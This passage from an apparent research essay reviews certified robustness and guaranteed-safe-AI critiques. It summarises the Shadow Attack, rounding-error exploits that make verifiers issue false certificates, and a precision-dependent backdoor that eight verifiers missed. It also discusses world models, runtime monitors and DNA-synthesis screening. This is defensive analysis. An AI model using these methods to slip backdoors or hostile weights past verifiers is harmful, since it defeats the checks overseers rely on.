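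The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 has the same problem to a lesser degree. Alterations at that radius succeeded 21% of the time when made by the program and 26% when made by hand. Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on the successful alterations. An undefended network matched people's labels on 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained for that radius matched none. These samples are small, but agreement with people's labels also fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks for larger radii.

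A different radius wouldn't solve this. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and so does random noise that people can't see. A network certified well beyond 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one certified to a smaller radius may change its label because of the noise. An ideal distance measure would always put images of the same thing closer together than images of different things. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label an image by finding the nearest labelled example.

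Most certificates for colour photographs have radii too small for this to matter yet. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, about three times the larger standard radius. Smoothing certificates on ImageNet rarely exceed an ℓ2 radius of about 2. If researchers learn to certify much larger radii, the norm ball will become a worse specification.

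### Attacks outside the assumed set

A large enough change moves an image outside the norm ball covered by its certificate, and the altered image may then receive a certificate of its own. The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), exploits this. It makes large changes that people hardly notice, because the changes are smooth and mostly lighten or darken the picture without shifting its colours. It also searches for an image well inside the region of a wrong class, where nearly all noisy copies get the same wrong label. Randomized smoothing then certifies the wrong answer, often with a large radius. The table gives average certified radii.

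| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, anyone who took a large radius as a sign of safety would trust the attacked images more than the natural ones. At σ = 0.12, the radii of the attacked images hardly vary, so a filter requiring a radius of at least 0.2 would accept nearly all of them and reject most natural images. The attack was less effective on ImageNet at the higher noise levels, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computation, and trying more might have improved the results.

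The attack also worked on networks trained with bound propagation. Ghiasi and colleagues tested eight large CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. On average, the networks gave correct, certified answers for 28.8% of natural images and wrong but certified answers for 32.7% of attacked ones.

All these certificates are valid. No image within the stated radius of the altered image gets a different label, and the published certified accuracies hold for attackers who stay within that radius. But researchers chose the radius for a benchmark, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

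### When the computer runs a different network

Most verifiers assume a network computes with exact numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, and found a point in the norm ball where the correct class had almost no lead. Then they made tiny random changes to that point until rounding changed the network's answer. They tried this on 64 images with five common ways of running the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the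 320 cases.

CROWN, a cruder verifier that uses linear relaxations, did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images in the test but none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds left room for error. This protection was accidental, and Jia and Rinard got CROWN to issue false certificates too when they chose the network's weights themselves. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar attacks on certificates for linear models and on another well-known verifier. It proposes defending against them with interval arithmetic that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

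Lipschitz certificates are also conservative, so they might absorb rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that does its own calculations exactly. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the standard radii found no ordinary images that broke a certificate.

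Murray tampered with an MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost perfectly, but on a computer the huge values leave large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of all those issued.

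Murray's repair is to keep the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and separately calculate E, a limit on how much rounding can reduce the lead of the correct class anywhere in the ball. The new certificate requires

lead > L × ε + E.

The table shows how much this reduces certified accuracy (in per cent), with DeepPoly, an older verifier based on linear relaxations, for comparison. The middle column gives results for a smaller E, calculated from extra measurements of the network taken at higher precision before deployment.

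| Network | Murray, exact numbers | Murray, with rounding | Murray, with measurements | DeepPoly, exact numbers | DeepPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

Allowing for rounding errors barely lowers results on MNIST but cuts Murray's result on CIFAR-10 by more than half. DeepPoly's result falls to 3%, even though this version undercounts the errors.

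In 16-bit arithmetic, neither method certified anything. Murray's certifier rejects any network with a layer whose number of inputs, multiplied by the largest relative error of a single operation, is 1 or more. For bfloat16, the format in which Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, that error is 1/256, so the certifier would reject a layer with 256 inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have thousands. The rule assumes that every step uses the same format. But graphics processors usually add up bfloat16 products more precisely, and LipNeXt's users could run the finished network in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so its certificates may be repairable with some loss of speed.

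Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help if the deployed network still rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a unit in an MNIST network that calculates a sum like the one above and uses the result to decide whether to activate a backdoor. One such network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, on a graphics processor, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, because the batch size changed the order of addition. They tested eight verifiers, including the one inside α,β-CROWN, and each missed at least two of their four kinds of backdoor. A verifier could cover a deployed network if it were given the exact order and precision of every operation, but many systems vary the order from run to run.

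Another approach is to verify the program code, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly, and gave no verdict on the rest. Some problems concern a single function, such as SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises but drops very slightly just above x = 15 in 32-bit arithmetic.

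Rounding seems to be a minor risk at useful radii for normally trained networks in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but it is a serious one when the weights come from someone untrustworthy. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that hold even if the AI system is hostile, so they can't assume that nobody has chosen the weights to exploit rounding.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, and may make them less so. Their main point is that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest input with a different label, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a deployed system has no correct labels to check against. An attacked image can have a certificate just as a clean one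 can, so they conclude that a certificate does not indicate whether someone has tampered with the input.

That is true of attackers who can make changes of any size, as Ghiasi and colleagues did. But suppose an attacker can't move an image further than ε. If the image that arrives has a certificate of radius ε, the original must have had the same predicted label, because it lies within that distance. The certificate proves that the attack didn't change the label, although the label may have been wrong from the start. How much a user can learn from a certificate therefore depends on whether attackers are really limited to ε.

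Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), which uses this information, found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The position paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

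Its other recommendations are mostly about making certificates useful outside research:

- Organisations should treat a certificate as one input to a wider process of managing risk, alongside human checks and other defences.
- Researchers should report memory use, running time and how easily the work can be split between processors, so that users can compare methods. The VNN-COMP competition does some of this, but not for smoothing or Lipschitz methods.
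- Tests should use data closer to real applications, and should explain what a given radius means for that data.
- Certificates should cover several norms at once, other kinds of change (such as edits to a sequence), and systems other than classifiers.
- The field needs shared, audited code. The model here is OpenDP, an open library for differential privacy, a mathematical way of protecting personal data.

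Cullen and colleagues argue that a partial guarantee may not be better than none, because people who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other protections. They call the result "security theater". This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that users of certified models have behaved this way. They recommend studying how users interpret claims of a guarantee.

### Whether world models have the same problem

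A guarantee for an AI system acting in the world depends on a world model, much as a robustness certificate depends on a norm ball. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers Andrew Dickson, who argues that such guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. He also objects that a proof about the world would need detailed measurements of the world's starting state, and that nobody can be sure the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

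Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model doesn't remove the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur. He thinks a proof that DNA is safe for humans is about a thousand years of microbiology away, because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

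The published reply accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but it argues mainly that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a world model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. If a machine is safe below 60 degrees, the model is good enough to prove the machine safe. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't.

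This also answers much of the objection about measurements, because a model that predicts limits rather than exact values may need only a range for each starting condition. The guarantee can itself be a limit, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating, rather than a promise that overheating will never happen.

A model can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to reproduce was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat. Modelling the rubber as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. The reply concedes that nobody has proved a limit on the springs' error, so this is evidence that simple models can work well, but not that they can support a proof. The reply relies on runtime monitors to detect when reality departs from the model, and proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant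 hardware to keep the machine consistent with the proof.

Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. The reply answers with the DNA synthesiser's cell-entry test, which looks for proteins that could get a virus into human cells. Checkers would need to simulate only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. They wouldn't learn how ill anyone would get, but if no protein could let the virus in, they could conclude that it won't infect people. According to the reply, even this simulation is too hard at present.

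The reply also argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect and correct them. It adds that AI tools could help experts write the models and look for gaps, provided that people can still check the result. An expert can forget a danger as easily when listing threats as when writing a model, so threat modelling has the same weakness.

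### Whether a conservative model stays useful

A sound model can be too conservative to be useful. DeepPoly's bounds become almost useless on CIFAR-10 once they allow for rounding, and predictions about the world can loosen in the same way. Suppose a room starts at 20 degrees and the model allows it to warm by up to 3 degrees an hour. If a machine in the room fails at 60 degrees, the proof covers only the first 13 hours, even if the room actually warms by one degree a day. Measuring the temperature every hour would fix this, because each reading replaces the accumulated worst case with the actual temperature. This remedy isn't available for predictions that can't be corrected along the way, such as those about the effects of releasing an organism.

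The cell-entry test has the same difficulty. The reply acknowledges that a test based on binding alone would catch many useful drugs as well as some gene therapies. It proposes developing antibodies against each protein that could let a virus into human cells, and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody works. That would allow far more sequences, but public safety would depend on detecting an outbreak and producing the right antibody in time. The model would therefore have to cover laboratories, factories and hospitals as well as proteins.

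The test may also be too narrow. It is conservative about viruses entering human cells, but a toxin can kill without any virus, and a virus that destroys crops never has to enter a human cell. A DNA synthesiser that relied on this test alone would have the weakness that Ghiasi and colleagues exploited, since an attacker could choose a danger the test does not cover. More tests could cover more dangers, but each would reject additional harmless sequences.

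### Norm balls and world models

Researchers adopted the norm ball because it was easy to work with. As Tramèr and colleagues explain, the natural definition of an adversarial example is any input that makes the model disagree with people, but that definition depends on human judgement of every possible image, whereas a norm can simply be calculated. The norm ball omits changes that are large under the norm but that people hardly notice, so it is not a conservative substitute for the natural definition. At some radii it also includes changes that turn one digit into another.

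Enlarging the ball doesn't make it a good conservative model either. A ball big enough to contain the Shadow Attack's changes could also contain images that show something else, and an accurate classifier could not give every image in that ball the same label. The set needs a different shape, and nobody knows how to specify that shape for images.

The failures of the norm ball are therefore weak evidence against the temperature model, because physics limits how fast a room can warm and engineers can check that limit with a thermometer. The failures are stronger evidence against models of anything that people define by judgement, such as whether a message is manipulative. If the result by Tramèr and colleagues carries over, specifying such a thing exactly may be as hard as building an AI system that recognises it perfectly. A cautious specification might be easier to write, but it would forbid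 an unknown number of harmless messages.

Tramèr et al. and Ghiasi et al. published their warnings in 2020, yet the leading results of 2026 still use ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, because a simple, shared target makes methods easy to compare. Developers who had to prove their systems safe would have a similar incentive to prefer world models that make the proof easy.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world model moves the problem, but the move can be worthwhile if the model is easier to check than the AI system. No proof can establish that a model allows everything that can really happen. People have to compare the model with observations, and they may never observe the case it leaves out. Engineers have decades of power grid measurements for that comparison, but far fewer measurements for proteins that nobody has made before.
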